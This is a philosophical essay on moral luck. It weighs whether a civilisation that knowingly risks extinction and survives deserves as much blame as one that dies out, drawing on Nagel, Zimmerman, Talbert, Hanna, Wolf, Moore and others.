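# Moral Luck and the Blame Owed by a Generation That Risks Extinction and Survives

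## The question: two civilisations, one gamble, two outcomes

Moral luck occurs when we rightly judge someone morally for something that depends partly on factors outside their control. Philosophers have mostly discussed it through small cases, such as two drunk drivers, one of whom gets home while the other hits a child. The same problem arises for choices that put everybody at risk.

Two civilisations each have eight billion people. Each badly wants something, such as a great increase in wealth, and the quickest way to get it carries a one-in-six chance of killing everyone. The decision-makers in both civilisations know the odds, have the same information and motives, and go ahead. One civilisation survives and enjoys what it gambled for, while the other dies out. Does the survivor deserve as much blame as the civilisation that died out?

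Just before the gamble, the expected death toll was about 1.3 billion in both civilisations. The actual toll was zero in one and eight billion in the other. Much of the disagreement is about whether blame should depend on the expected toll or the actual toll.

The one-in-six figure is loosely based on a real estimate. Lofthouse (2020), in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has about a one-in-six chance of not getting through the next hundred years, the same as the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. Ord's estimate includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, and it combines many separate dangers, whereas the twin civilisations accept their risk in a single decision.

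The closest historical case to the surviving civilisation is the generation that lived through the Cold War. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, recalled in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) that President Kennedy, at one stage of the 1962 Cuban crisis, put the odds of nuclear war somewhere between one in three and even. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said long after retiring, "It's no credit to us that we escaped", though he credited Kennedy and Khrushchev with wisdom as well as luck. Rees would not have accepted even a one-in-six chance of such a war if the alternative had been a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The war he had in mind would have killed hundreds of millions but not caused extinction, and Kennedy's odds were one man's guess. Still, people lived under a similar gamble, and most of them never agreed to it.

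### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether the survivor is "as bad" as its twin could be asking any of these:

1. Was the act wrong?
2. How much blame do the people who chose it deserve?
3. What do they deserve blame for?
4. What do they owe afterwards, and to whom?

An answer to one does not settle the others. A person can act wrongly but deserve little blame, because a threat or an honest mistake excuses them. Two people can deserve equal blame while only one of them is to blame for a death. A person can also owe something without having done wrong. Frick shows this last point in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality* with Joel Feinberg's case of a hiker who is caught in a deadly storm, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker acted permissibly, and nobody would blame them, but they still have a duty to pay for the furniture.

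Extinction makes the fourth question strange, because nobody in the destroyed civilisation is left to apologise or to accept an apology. But blameworthiness is how much blame someone deserves, which is different from whether anyone does or should blame them. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that blaming a blameworthy person can be counterproductive, or hypocritical if the critic has done the same thing. If people can still deserve blame when no suitable critic is left, they can presumably still deserve it when no critic is left at all, so the question about the dead civilisation still makes sense.

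Blameworthiness also differs from the badness of a result. An asteroid that killed eight billion people would be as bad as the failed gamble, but no one would be to blame for it. Everyone in this debate can agree that the destroyed civilisation suffered a far worse outcome, but they disagree about whether that outcome makes the people who took the gamble any more blameworthy.

### The control principle and the drunk drivers

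The shortest argument for treating the two civilisations alike rests on the control principle, the claim that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for was under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives a corollary: two people should not receive different moral assessments if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control. By construction, the two civilisations differ only by chance. If the principle holds for blame, they deserve the same amount.

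The principle is attractive because we apply it all the time. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, the urge to blame her goes away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two careful drivers who obey every rule of the road. A dog runs under the wheels of one of them and dies, but we are reluctant to think worse of that driver.

*Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979), the essay that did most to set the terms of the debate, offers a reason for this reluctance. Nagel argues that blaming someone means judging the person, which is different from judging that an event was bad. Once we see that something merely happened to a person, blaming them for it no longer seems justified. He adds that we find the principle that blame requires control convincing again when someone shows us a new way in which control was missing, even in a case we had not considered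 before. He therefore denies that the principle is a rash generalisation that a few counterexamples could overturn.

Yet we just as readily make judgements that break the principle. Nagel describes a drunk driver who swerves on to the pavement and has no control over whether anyone is walking there. If the pavement is empty, he has committed a fairly minor offence and will reproach himself mildly, but if people are walking there, he is to blame for their deaths.

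In Frick's version of the case, Lara and Ursula set out equally drunk and equally indifferent to other people's safety, each with a 98 per cent chance of getting home without incident and a 2 per cent chance of killing someone. Lara gets home. Ursula kills a child. Frick then adds Rita, who is far drunker, has a 40 per cent chance of killing someone, and also gets home. Nearly everyone will rank Rita as worse than Lara, but comparing Rita with Ursula is harder. If outcomes make no difference to blame, Rita is worse, because Ursula is then no worse than Lara. Those who think outcomes do matter can say that Ursula is worse, even though she took a twentieth of the risk. The same question arises for civilisations if we add a third that accepted a 40 per cent chance of extinction and survived. Someone who blames the destroyed civilisation more than its surviving twin still has to decide whether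 it was also worse than this more reckless survivor.

Murder and attempted murder are a similar pair. An attempt usually carries a lower penalty, even when the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet, as in Nagel's example. This difference may not tell us much about what offenders deserve, because legislators can have other reasons for it, and some legal codes punish certain attempts the same as completed crimes.

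One of Nagel's cases seems harder to explain away. Someone has carelessly left the bath running with a baby in it. As they rush upstairs, they already know that if the baby has drowned they have done something awful, and that if it has not they have merely been careless. They can judge each outcome before knowing which has occurred, so the judgement is not just a product of shock. Nagel takes this to show that it is a genuine moral judgement, though it could still be mistaken. A citizen of either civilisation could have made a similar judgement about each outcome the night before the gamble.

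### Four kinds of luck

Luck in results is only one of the ways in which chance reaches the things we judge people for. Nagel lists four:

- Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is. We condemn an envious man for his envy even if he hides it perfectly, and he did not choose to feel it.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices one happens to face. A man who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have led a harmless life had business taken him to Argentina in 1930.
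- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. If a murderer's decision followed inevitably from causes that were in place before his birth, this is the old problem of free will.
- Outcome luck, also called resultant luck, is luck in how an action turns out. Lara and Ursula differ in nothing else.

The main subject here is outcome luck, which the twin civilisations isolate because their people have the same characters, face the same choice and arrive at it by the same route. Circumstantial luck matters only when we ask why these generations had to face such a choice at all. People who lived before anyone could end the world never faced it, and we cannot say what they would have chosen.

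The list also shows that the control principle applies to more than results. If we use it to set results aside, we judge only the choice. But the choice depended on circumstances and character, which depended on earlier causes, and the agent did not fully control any of these. If we apply the principle consistently, Nagel writes, the area left for moral judgement shrinks "to an extensionless point". So anyone who uses it to show that the twins are equally guilty must explain why it doesn't also show that they are equally innocent. Some philosophers apply the principle only to outcomes and accept the other three kinds of luck. Others doubt that any such limit is principled.

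### Reckless gambles, judged before and after

Neither civilisation wanted anyone to die. Their fault, if they are at fault, is recklessness, consciously taking an unjustified risk of harm to others. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law in the United States, also requires that the risk be substantial and that disregarding it be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person, by contrast, fails to notice a risk they should have noticed, and a person who intends a harm consciously aims at it. An extinction gamble is a choice that knowingly exposes humanity to a real chance of extinction for the sake of some other aim. It is reckless whenever nothing justifies it.

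We can judge a choice ex ante, by what the people making it could have known at the time, or ex post, in light of what happened. In a standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* takes from Frank Jackson, the two judgements differ. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure scores 100, partial relief 90 and death minus 100, gambling on B or C has an expected value of 0, while drug A scores 90. If Jill prescribes B and it happens to be the cure, she has picked the best option judged by the facts, but we would still blame her.

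That is good evidence that a lucky result does not remove blame, and it counts against excusing the surviving civilisation simply because it survived. But it is no evidence about whether the result affects how much blame is deserved, since we can blame lucky Jill and still think she would have deserved more blame had the patient died.

Judging ex ante can mean judging by what people believed or by what their evidence supported. A civilisation could convince itself that the odds were one in a million when its evidence supported one in six. The twins believed the odds were one in six, which is what their evidence supported.

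The puzzle assumes that the gamble was unjustified. Suppose instead that an asteroid had an even chance of wiping everyone out, and that the only way to deflect it carried a one-in-six chance of doing the same. Most people would think it right to try. If the attempt then killed everyone, those who made it would resemble a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nagel says that such a driver will feel terrible about his part in the death but has nothing to reproach himself for. Similarly, their bad luck would not make them guilty. Justified gambles are hard to tell from unjustified ones in practice, and some philosophers think it cannot always be done in advance. Even Nagel, who thinks that success can justify a violent revolution, allows that some things are "so risky, that no results can make them all right".

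Philosophers have given or suggested four answers about the two civilisations. The first is that they deserve equal blame, because nothing under their control differed. The second is that the destroyed civilisation deserves more, because its people caused the deaths that the others only risked. The third, derived from Bernard Williams's example of a painter who leaves his family for his art, is that only the outcome can settle whether the choice was justified. The fourth is that imposing such a risk on people wrongs them whatever the outcome.

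## Equal blame: luck cannot change what a generation deserves

The idea that people deserve blame for their choices and not for the results is much older than the modern debate about moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Immanuel Kant with the classic statement of this view. Kant wrote that a good will is not good because of what it achieves. Even if bad luck kept it from accomplishing anything, it would still shine "like a jewel", and its worth would not depend on whether it was useful. Adam Smith held that all praise and blame must in the end belong to "the intention or affection of the heart", though he noticed that people often judge by results.

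Kant's passage is about good wills that fail. The argument about the twin civilisations depends on the reverse claim, that a bad will is no better for happening to do no harm. It also depends on a fairly broad idea of the will that covers reckless choices as well as intended harms. Both civilisations had fully agreed to the gamble before the result came in. If Kant and Smith are right, nothing afterwards could make that decision better or worse.

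### More to blame for, but not more to blame

The obvious reply is that the people of the destroyed civilisation killed everyone and the survivors did not. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who rejects moral luck more thoroughly than almost anyone, accepts this. He distinguishes the scope of blame (what someone is to blame for) from its degree (how much they are to blame). In his example, George and Georg are gunmen with identical plans. George shoots and kills Henry, while Georg shoots at Henrik and, by luck, fails to kill him.

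Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, breaks Zimmerman's reasoning into steps. Luck cannot affect how responsible someone is. Only luck separates the person who killed from the person who didn't, so they are responsible to the same degree. But only one of them is responsible for a death, so the scope of their responsibility differs. Zimmerman concludes that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing" (quoted in Rolffs, 2023, *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*).

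Gunmen mean to kill, so they are an imperfect model for a civilisation that was only reckless. *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* describes a closer case. Two people each shoot at a target, knowing that two young girls are playing nearby. One hits only the target, and the other kills a girl who has just come out of the bushes. The second person is to blame for killing her as well as for taking a large risk, but the two are equally blameworthy because they took the same risk.

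This case is nearly the same as that of the twins, with eight billion people in place of the girls. Both civilisations are to blame for the gamble. The destroyed one is also to blame for eight billion deaths and for the loss of everyone who would have been born later. On Zimmerman's view, it is to blame for more things but is not more to blame. The fact that only one civilisation killed everybody shows a difference in the scope of blame, but does not settle the degree.

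Andrew Khoury, another opponent of outcome luck, argues that if the scope of responsibility doesn't matter, we should drop the idea. He thinks people are responsible only for their "willings", the mental part of an action. Rolffs illustrates the view with an assassin who, without knowing it, is a brain in a vat. He believes he is aiming and firing, but nothing happens outside the simulation. If he is exactly as responsible as a real assassin, and for the same things, then neither of them can be responsible for anything beyond what went on in their minds. By this reasoning, the destroyed civilisation is not even responsible for the deaths. Rolffs objects that this makes most of what we ordinarily say about responsibility false. He prefers to recognise two kinds: internal responsibility for willings, which luck in results never affects, and external responsibility for actions and their outcomes,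 which it does affect. The twins would then have equal internal responsibility but very unequal external responsibility.

Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, offers a simpler way to keep calling people "blameworthy for" a death. In a weak sense, the phrase means that the death resulted from motives and intentions that already made them blameworthy. Talbert objects only to a stronger sense, in which the death makes them deserve more blame. The weak sense may help to settle who should compensate the victims, but it can't do so here, because extinction leaves nobody to pay or be paid, and a generation that survives has no deaths to compensate for.

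### The coach and the last shot

So far, the case for equal blame rests on the assumption that luck cannot affect the degree of blame. Two recent arguments are meant to support it with more than the control principle.

Enoch (2019), in *Playing the Hand You're Dealt*, starts with how we judge rationality. Suppose a basketball coach must decide who takes the last shot in a tied game. We judge how rational her choice was by the probabilities she had to go on, whether or not the ball goes in. So at least one familiar way of evaluating decisions ignores luck in results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, this shows only that moral evaluation could work in the same way. Enoch's reason for wanting it to is that we care about how people will behave in future, and how well someone chose in the situation they faced predicts this better than how the choice turned out.

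The point about prediction fits the survivors well. A civilisation that keeps accepting one-in-six gambles has less than an even chance of surviving four of them ((5/6)⁴ is about 0.48), so anyone worried about its future should look at its willingness to gamble and ignore its one survival. The point fits the destroyed civilisation badly, because the dead have no future conduct to predict. Perhaps we are assessing a type of decision-maker, which is the same in both cases, but then the interest in prediction no longer explains why we should blame these particular people.

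The encyclopedia entry mentions other doubts. People do use past outcomes to predict behaviour, rationally or not, and some philosophers who also explain blame by its function conclude that outcomes matter. The entry still treats the parallel with rationality as promising on its own, and suggests that anyone who wants to treat the moral case differently must justify doing so.

An opponent can try to meet that burden by pointing out that the coach who loses has not wronged anyone. Rationality concerns how well a person pursues their aims with the information available, so the result of a decision does not affect how rational it was. Blame also concerns what people do to each other, and the destroyed civilisation did something to its people that the survivor did not. Enoch's argument is good evidence that both civilisations decided equally badly, but weaker evidence that they deserve equal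 blame, because those who blame the destroyed civilisation more need not think that its decision was less rational.

### Blame without a theory of causation

Talbert argues more directly against this opponent, using two cases from the philosopher Sara Bernstein. In one, two assassins shoot a man, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, the victim is hardier and dies only because both bullets hit. The question is which pair of assassins contributed more to their victim's death.

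Which assassins contribute more to the death depends on what causation is. If causing a death means supplying the energy that brings it about, each assassin in the first pair contributes more, because each supplied enough to kill, while each in the second pair supplied only part of what was needed. If it means doing something without which the death would not have happened, each assassin in the second pair contributes more, because either could have saved the victim by not firing, and neither assassin in the first pair could have. Bernstein proposes that responsibility for an outcome is proportional to causal contribution. If blame is in turn proportional to responsibility, we would have to choose a theory of causation before we could say which assassins are more to blame.

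Talbert finds it very hard to believe that how much blame the assassins deserve could depend on the nature of causation. Someone who changed their mind about causation would have learned nothing new about the assassins' attitudes or intentions, and so would have no reason to resent either pair more or less than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an outcome could affect blame only through the agent's causal connection to it, so if the causal contribution is irrelevant, the outcome is too.

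That step is open to question, because one could hold that killing someone adds to blame but one's exact share in the killing does not. All four assassins helped kill someone, and the two cases differ only in how much each contributed, whereas the twins differ in whether anybody died.

But Talbert also discusses cases in which the whole causal connection is missing. In one, a man sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save the child, and decides not to. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him. Carolina Sartorio, exploring what a belief in outcome luck would commit us to, says that he is not responsible for the child's death and is therefore less blameworthy. Talbert agrees that the man is not responsible for the death but denies that this makes him less blameworthy, because the sharks don't make his decision any better. This case is a better parallel for the twins,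 and Talbert's verdict on it is easy to accept.

These cases rest on Talbert's view that to blame someone is to resent them, and that resentment is appropriate when they show disregard, a failure to give other people the moral consideration they are entitled to. A death is not itself disregard, and it cannot add to the disregard that led to it. Before the gamble, anyone in either civilisation could have resented the decision-makers for thinking that growth was worth a one-in-six chance of killing everyone. This seems to be the best argument for equal blame, because it explains why results are irrelevant instead of just insisting that luck is. Talbert adds that bad results make blameworthy motives more noticeable, so people whose recklessness does no harm may get less blame than they deserve.

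Gerald Lang tries to show that results can affect disregard. In his example, Dylan and Akira each choose at random between two buttons, knowing that either will injure innocent strangers but not how badly. Dylan's button kills ten people, and Akira's breaks one person's arm. Lang argues that the results retrospectively settle how bad their intentions were, so Dylan's were worse. Talbert grants that Dylan's intention is more regrettable, but denies that it involved greater disregard. That seems right, since Akira cared no more than Dylan about what the buttons did. Talbert's reply will not persuade someone who thinks that blame depends on more than disregard, and the case for blaming the destroyed civilisation more has to start from that view.

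### Generations that had no power to gamble

Nagel warned of a regress from luck in results back to luck in circumstances and character. Hartman traces it using five drivers, and the table pairs each driver with a civilisation.

| Hartman's driver | A comparable civilisation | What luck decided |
|---|---|---|
| Killer drives home drunk and kills a pedestrian | Gambles and dies out | The result |
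| Merely Reckless drives in the same way and kills no one | Gambles and survives | The result |
| No Start gets into her car drunk, but the engine fails | Decides to gamble, but the equipment fails before anyone is in danger | Whether the plan could go ahead |
| Works Tonight would have driven drunk, but has to work and misses the party | Would have gambled, but lives before the technology exists | Whether the choice arose |
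| Scarred Childhood never drives drunk, because a drunk driver killed her father | Refuses to gamble, because an earlier disaster made it cautious | What kind of people they became |

If it is unfair to blame Killer more than Merely Reckless because only luck separates them, it looks just as unfair to blame Merely Reckless more than No Start, and so on down the table. Hartman concludes that fairness can't justify stopping partway. A perfectly fair morality would have to give everyone the same opportunities to deserve praise and avoid blame, which people would have only if they had created themselves out of nothing. Nobody can do that, so nobody would be responsible for anything. The alternative is to accept that unfairness is no objection to outcome luck either.

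The civilisation that never had the technology is the most troubling of these, because it resembles every generation before nuclear weapons. Some of those generations would probably have taken the gamble, since rulers who staked whole cities on a war might well have staked the species, given the means and a large enough prize. If luck is irrelevant to blame, the generations that would have gambled deserve as much blame as the twins, although they never risked extinction.

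Zimmerman accepts this. Works Tonight neither drove nor planned to drive, so there is nothing she is to blame for, and the scope of her responsibility is zero. Yet on his view she is as blameworthy as Merely Reckless, because she would freely have driven drunk if she had gone to the party. He calls this being responsible "tout court". Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, also judge people by what they would have done in other circumstances. They think we are reluctant to do so because it is hard to know what someone would have done. A pre-nuclear generation that would have gambled would therefore be as blameworthy as the twins, though there is nothing it is to blame for.

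Some critics deny that anyone can be to blame without being to blame for something. Even if someone can, Zimmerman admits that his view "opens up the floodgates". Indefinitely many things are true about what each of us would do in other circumstances, so on his view each of us is responsible to indefinitely many degrees at once. A generation that would have gambled with extinction in some circumstances might have made great sacrifices to prevent it in others, and would apparently deserve both blame and praise. Calling the twins equally blameworthy then tells us very little, since nearly every generation might be their equal in some respect.

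Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, argues that what people would have done in other circumstances does not make them as guilty as if they had done it. In one example, Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids driving past. If people are as guilty as they would be in other circumstances, Jimmy is as guilty as someone who broke the promise. But he doesn't seem guilty at all to Hanna, partly because he has taken such care to keep it.

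The example also applies to civilisations. Suppose a third civilisation could develop the technology behind the gamble, but bans it because it realises it could not resist using it. This is about the most responsible thing a weak-willed civilisation could do. A view is mistaken if it implies that this civilisation deserves as much blame as the one that killed everyone.

Zimmerman's defenders could say that only circumstances outside a person's control count. Jimmy chooses his route, so his weakness would not count against him. Hanna replies that if the McDonald's closed, Jimmy would lose that control and become as guilty as a promise-breaker, which is absurd. Likewise, the cautious civilisation would become guilty on the day it ran out of the materials it had refused to use.

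Another of Hanna's characters, Jenny, lives in a stable and isolated utopia and has never fully developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. In conditions like those of Nazi Germany, she would collaborate. Hanna denies that she is as culpable as a real collaborator, because such conditions are so remote from her life that she has no strong reason to worry about how she would behave in them. Most earlier generations were in a similar position. Bronze Age villagers, for example, had no reason to consider what they would do with a machine that could kill everybody. Hanna admits to more unease about people whom luck stops in the middle of a plan. In one version of Zimmerman's example, Georg is bent on killing and fails to shoot only because a truck blocks his view. A civilisation whose equipment fails at the last moment is more like Georg than Jenny.

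There may also be no fact about what the village would have done. Some philosophers deny that there are truths about how people would freely act in situations they never meet. Zimmerman suggests using probabilities instead. If there is a 99 per cent chance that Georg would have fired, then either he is 99 per cent as responsible as George, or there is a 99 per cent chance that he is equally responsible. Hanna objects with a case in which Georg gets a clear shot and decides not to take it. It is still true that he would probably have fired, but he is obviously not 99 per cent as guilty as a murderer.

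Hanna also denies that the control principle entails its corollary, that people who differ only by luck deserve the same assessment. George controlled his murder and Georg controlled his plan, so we can assess each for what he controlled and still judge George more harshly, because a murder is worse than a plan. The corollary therefore needs separate support. The usual appeal is to fairness, but Hanna doubts that chances to distinguish or disgrace oneself have to be fairly distributed. He is less confident about luck in results than about luck in circumstances, though he is inclined to think that the same answer applies to both.

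### Equal prospects instead of equal records

Philip Swenson allows that people who never faced a serious choice end up deserving less praise or blame than people who did, and denies that this is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his proposal with two women who each go for a walk along a river. Alice comes across a drowning child and rescues him. Claire would probably have done the same, but she meets nobody. It looks as if Alice had an opportunity to earn praise that Claire never had. But Alice also had an opportunity to earn blame. Suppose she had a 90 per cent chance of completing the rescue, which earns 10 units of praise, and that not rescuing the child would have earned 90 units of blame. Her expected desert, the average of what she might come to deserve weighted by the chances, was:

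0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

Claire's was also zero. What Alice came to deserve beyond that was due to her own free action.

A generation with the power to gamble is like Alice, and one without it is like Claire. If the first has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, and earns 10 units of praise for refusing or 90 units of blame for gambling, its expected desert is zero, the same as that of a generation born too early to gamble. Being born before nuclear weapons is then neither a moral advantage nor a disadvantage, and we do not have to blame Bronze Age villagers for what they might have done.

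The amounts of praise and blame change with the difficulty of the choice. Swenson told William & Mary, his university, that people in easy circumstances get less credit for doing the right thing "because more is expected of you". If pressure left a generation only a 10 per cent chance of refusing, it might deserve 90 units of praise for refusing and 10 units of blame for giving in, since 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 is also zero. That is plausible when the pressure comes from outside, such as a threat of conquest, but much less so when greed causes the low chance, because a greedier civilisation would then deserve less blame for the same gamble. The chances would have to reflect how hard the situation made it to refuse, which would be difficult to separate from a civilisation's character.

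The encyclopedia entry raises a different objection, that people can deserve blame for failing to exercise their agency. A generation might drift into risking extinction without anyone deciding to, and still be blameworthy. It would then deserve more blame than a generation that never had the opportunity to take that risk, and the difference would come from the opportunity rather than from anything it chose.

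The twins raise a more basic difficulty, because equal expected desert does not rule out outcome luck. Suppose that any civilisation that takes the gamble deserves 90 units of blame. Suppose instead that survivors deserve none and a destroyed civilisation deserves 540. Since the chance of destruction is one in six, the expected blame is 90 either way. But in the second case one twin ends up with all the blame, even though both faced the same prospects when they chose. Swenson avoids this by also requiring that differences in what people actually deserve come from their own free choices. That requirement is what makes the twins equal, and someone who believes in outcome luck denies it. The proposal therefore helps with earlier generations but gives no new reason to blame the twins equally.

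### What equal blame holds fixed

A defender of equal blame probably does better to argue that results are special than that luck never matters. *Drawing a Line* (Demirtas 2025) defends this position, which it calls the most popular in the debate. It argues that other kinds of luck can affect what makes a person responsible, but the results of an action cannot. Talbert's account reaches much the same conclusion because it judges people by the motives and intentions they actually had. The twins had the same motives and intentions, and so did the civilisation whose equipment failed. The villagers had no intentions about extinction, so they are not to blame, whatever they might have done in our position. Hartman could still say that this is unfair to the twins, but his argument is directed at people who reject outcome luck because it is unfair, and Talbert doesn't rely on unfairness.

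Two civilisations deserve equal blame if they had the same evidence and accepted the same odds for the same reasons. If the odds differ, the blame can differ too. Other things being equal, a civilisation that survives after accepting a 40 per cent risk of extinction deserves more blame than one that dies out after accepting a lower risk, though this conclusion is uncomfortable.

Knowing that the twins deserve equal blame does not settle how much they deserve. As Hanna points out, we can hold that George and Georg are equally culpable and still think neither is as culpable as we usually take murderers to be. We could blame the survivors as much as people who killed eight billion, or blame the dead only as much as people who took a terrible risk and hurt nobody. The control principle gives no reason to prefer either option. Talbert's account at least suggests looking at how little the decision-makers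 cared about the people they put at risk. Risking everyone's life to get richer presumably shows very little concern for them, but that alone does not settle how it compares with deliberate murder.

The equality also applies only to the gamble itself. The survivors go on to make new choices, and they will deserve praise or blame for those too. They might be horrified and dismantle the machinery, or they might celebrate and start planning another round. Surviving is therefore luck in circumstances as well as in results, because it gives them a second decision that their dead twins will never face. Zimmerman would ask what the dead would have done with that decision. Anyone who judges only actual choices has to accept that the two generations' records can differ after the first gamble, and that survivors who gamble again will have more to answer for than the dead.

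## Greater blame: catastrophe adds to guilt

Anyone who blames the destroyed civilisation more must think blame depends on what people end up doing to others, not only on how little they cared about those people. We often judge people this way in politics, where a few leaders gamble on behalf of millions.

### Political gambles judged by their results

In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, signed the Munich agreement, which let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Nagel imagines that Hitler had then died of a heart attack. Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but his decision would not be the "great moral disaster" that people remember. Yet he would have known and wanted the same things when he signed.

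Nagel also imagines the American Revolution failing bloodily and leading to worse repression. Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, he thinks, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots. The Decembrists, who persuaded Russian troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825, did fail. They would be heroes if they had won, but because they lost, Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered.

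Nagel argues that in such cases the result determines what a person has done. The leaders of the destroyed civilisation killed everyone, while the survivors' leaders only risked doing so. Chamberlain is a closer parallel than the revolutionaries, because on Nagel's account he did wrong either way and the result made it worse. The revolutionaries may have been justified, but nothing justified the twins' gamble.

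Later events may have convinced us that Chamberlain should have seen what Hitler was like. If so, we are judging how he handled the evidence he had in 1938, not the outcome, and Hitler's death from a heart attack would only have made the mistake harder to notice. Nagel's examples show that we blame people for how their gambles turn out, but they don't show that we should, and he doesn't claim that we are right to. He compares the practice to strict liability, in which the law holds people liable without fault, and says that this seems irrational as a moral position.

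### Moore's argument from guilt

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, thinks that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy than people who don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this best explains why we resent them more, why we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves, and why we feel, when facing a decision, that its consequences matter to the moral quality of our choice. *Wrongdoing by Results* (Gardner, 2012) quotes his summary that we feel so guilty "because we are so guilty".

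Suppose that the destroyed twin civilisation takes a year to die. Its leaders live long enough to see what they have done, and they feel far worse than the surviving twin's leaders ever will. Its dying citizens also resent them far more than the survivors resent their own leaders. On Moore's view, these feelings are evidence that the destroyed civilisation's leaders deserve more blame.

Gardner agrees with Moore's conclusion but thinks this argument gives it no support. Feeling guiltier shows that we are guiltier only if the extra feeling of guilt is appropriate, and it is appropriate only if causing harm makes us guiltier, which is what Moore is trying to prove. Nobody would be persuaded by the same argument about beliefs: we believe that causing harm makes us guiltier, we believe it because it is true, and therefore it is true. Gardner sees no reason to trust emotions more than beliefs.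 Someone who grew up among prejudiced people may feel uneasy at seeing two men kiss, even though he firmly believes there is nothing wrong with it.

Moore answers that we should trust the emotions that are virtuous to feel. A driver who killed a child and felt no worse than if he had missed her would seem to lack something. Gardner replies that we cannot tell whether an emotion is virtuous until we know whether the thought behind it is true. For example, it is not virtuous to be angry with someone who has done nothing to be angry about.

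Gardner is right that the feelings don't prove Moore's conclusion, but they could still be evidence for it if greater blameworthiness explains them better than anything else does.

### Agent-regret and Wolf's nameless virtue

Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret, the painful thought that it would have been much better if he had acted otherwise. A bystander would also be sorry about the death, but the driver may want to make amends for it. So people can feel terrible about harm they caused without being blameworthy.

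Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, extends this to people who were at fault. Two truck drivers neglect their brakes, which makes an accident ten per cent more likely. One of them kills a child. He has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and feels he must do something for the family. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning and books a brake check. He drives again that day without difficulty.

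Wolf thinks the two drivers are equally blameworthy. Yet we would be appalled if the first felt only what the second feels, and we would worry about the second if he felt as bad as the first. She explains this by a virtue she says has no name, that of taking responsibility for the results of what we do beyond what our fault strictly requires. It leads someone who has broken a vase to offer to pay for it even when it is unclear whose fault it was. We expect this offer from the person who broke the vase, but would find it generous and slightly puzzling from a bystander. Wolf sees this virtue partly as a kind of generosity and partly as accepting that our effects on the world are part of who we are.

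She adds that the first driver's friends would be right to console him by pointing out how small his fault was and how much was luck. This is awkward for Moore, because if the driver felt guiltier only because he was guiltier, his friends would be talking him out of a correct judgement.

Moore replies that we are not especially likely to confuse agent-regret with guilt, and Gardner agrees. Moore also argues that if people who cause more harm ought to blame themselves more, we have no good reason left to deny that they are more blameworthy. Wolf can answer that the driver hasn't confused the two feelings. When a faulty act causes harm, guilt and agent-regret blend into one feeling, and no principle determines how much guilt goes with a given degree of blameworthiness. The driver can therefore be right to blame himself more without being more blameworthy.

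Wolf's account explains well how the leaders of the dying civilisation feel, but it explains their citizens' resentment less well, because the nameless virtue belongs to people who cause harm, and the citizens are victims of the harm. Darren Domsky similarly objects that we don't just want people who cause more harm to blame themselves more; we also judge them to be more blameworthy. Wolf does say that blaming gives victims an outlet for the emotions that their suffering arouses, which may explain why the citizens' resentment is so strong. But it would be hard to tell a dying citizen that she has no more reason to resent her leaders than the survivors have to resent theirs. Moore's argument is most convincing here, though we might hesitate to tell her this simply because it would be cruel.

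The twins' fault is also more serious than the truck drivers'. Neglecting one's brakes is fairly minor, so we can accept that the lucky driver feels fine the next day, but we would be appalled if the survivors' leaders felt fine the day after risking everyone's lives. The difference in what the leaders of the two civilisations ought to feel should be smaller, relative to their fault, than the difference between the drivers.

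### Choosing to gamble

Moore also argues from the meaning of "luck". Suppose two gunmen fire in the same way from the same distance. One hits his target, but a freak wind blows the other's bullet off course. We wouldn't ordinarily call the first gunman lucky, although he had no control over the wind. Moore concludes that by "luck" we usually mean a freakish departure from what is normal, not just a lack of control. He accepts that morality should be immune to freakish events, but not that it should ignore every result we don't fully control.

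In this sense, the destroyed civilisation was not especially unlucky, because extinction had a one-in-six chance of happening and its leaders knew it might. But Hartman, who also believes in outcome luck, argues in *Accepting Moral Luck* that the debate doesn't depend on the word "luck". Nobody would call it lucky that the sun rose today, though none of us controlled it. However we define luck, we still have to explain how something outside people's control could make them more blameworthy.

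Michael Otsuka thinks bad luck can add to people's blame if they could have avoided blame altogether. The encyclopedia entry explains his view with a distinction from debates about equality. Option luck is luck in a risk that someone could have anticipated and declined, and all other luck is brute luck. A careful driver who hits a dog has only had bad brute luck, so she is not to blame. A reckless driver could have avoided all blame by driving carefully, so Otsuka thinks she deserves more blame if she kills a dog than if she hits nothing. Both civilisations could have refused to gamble, so on this view the one that lost can deserve more blame.

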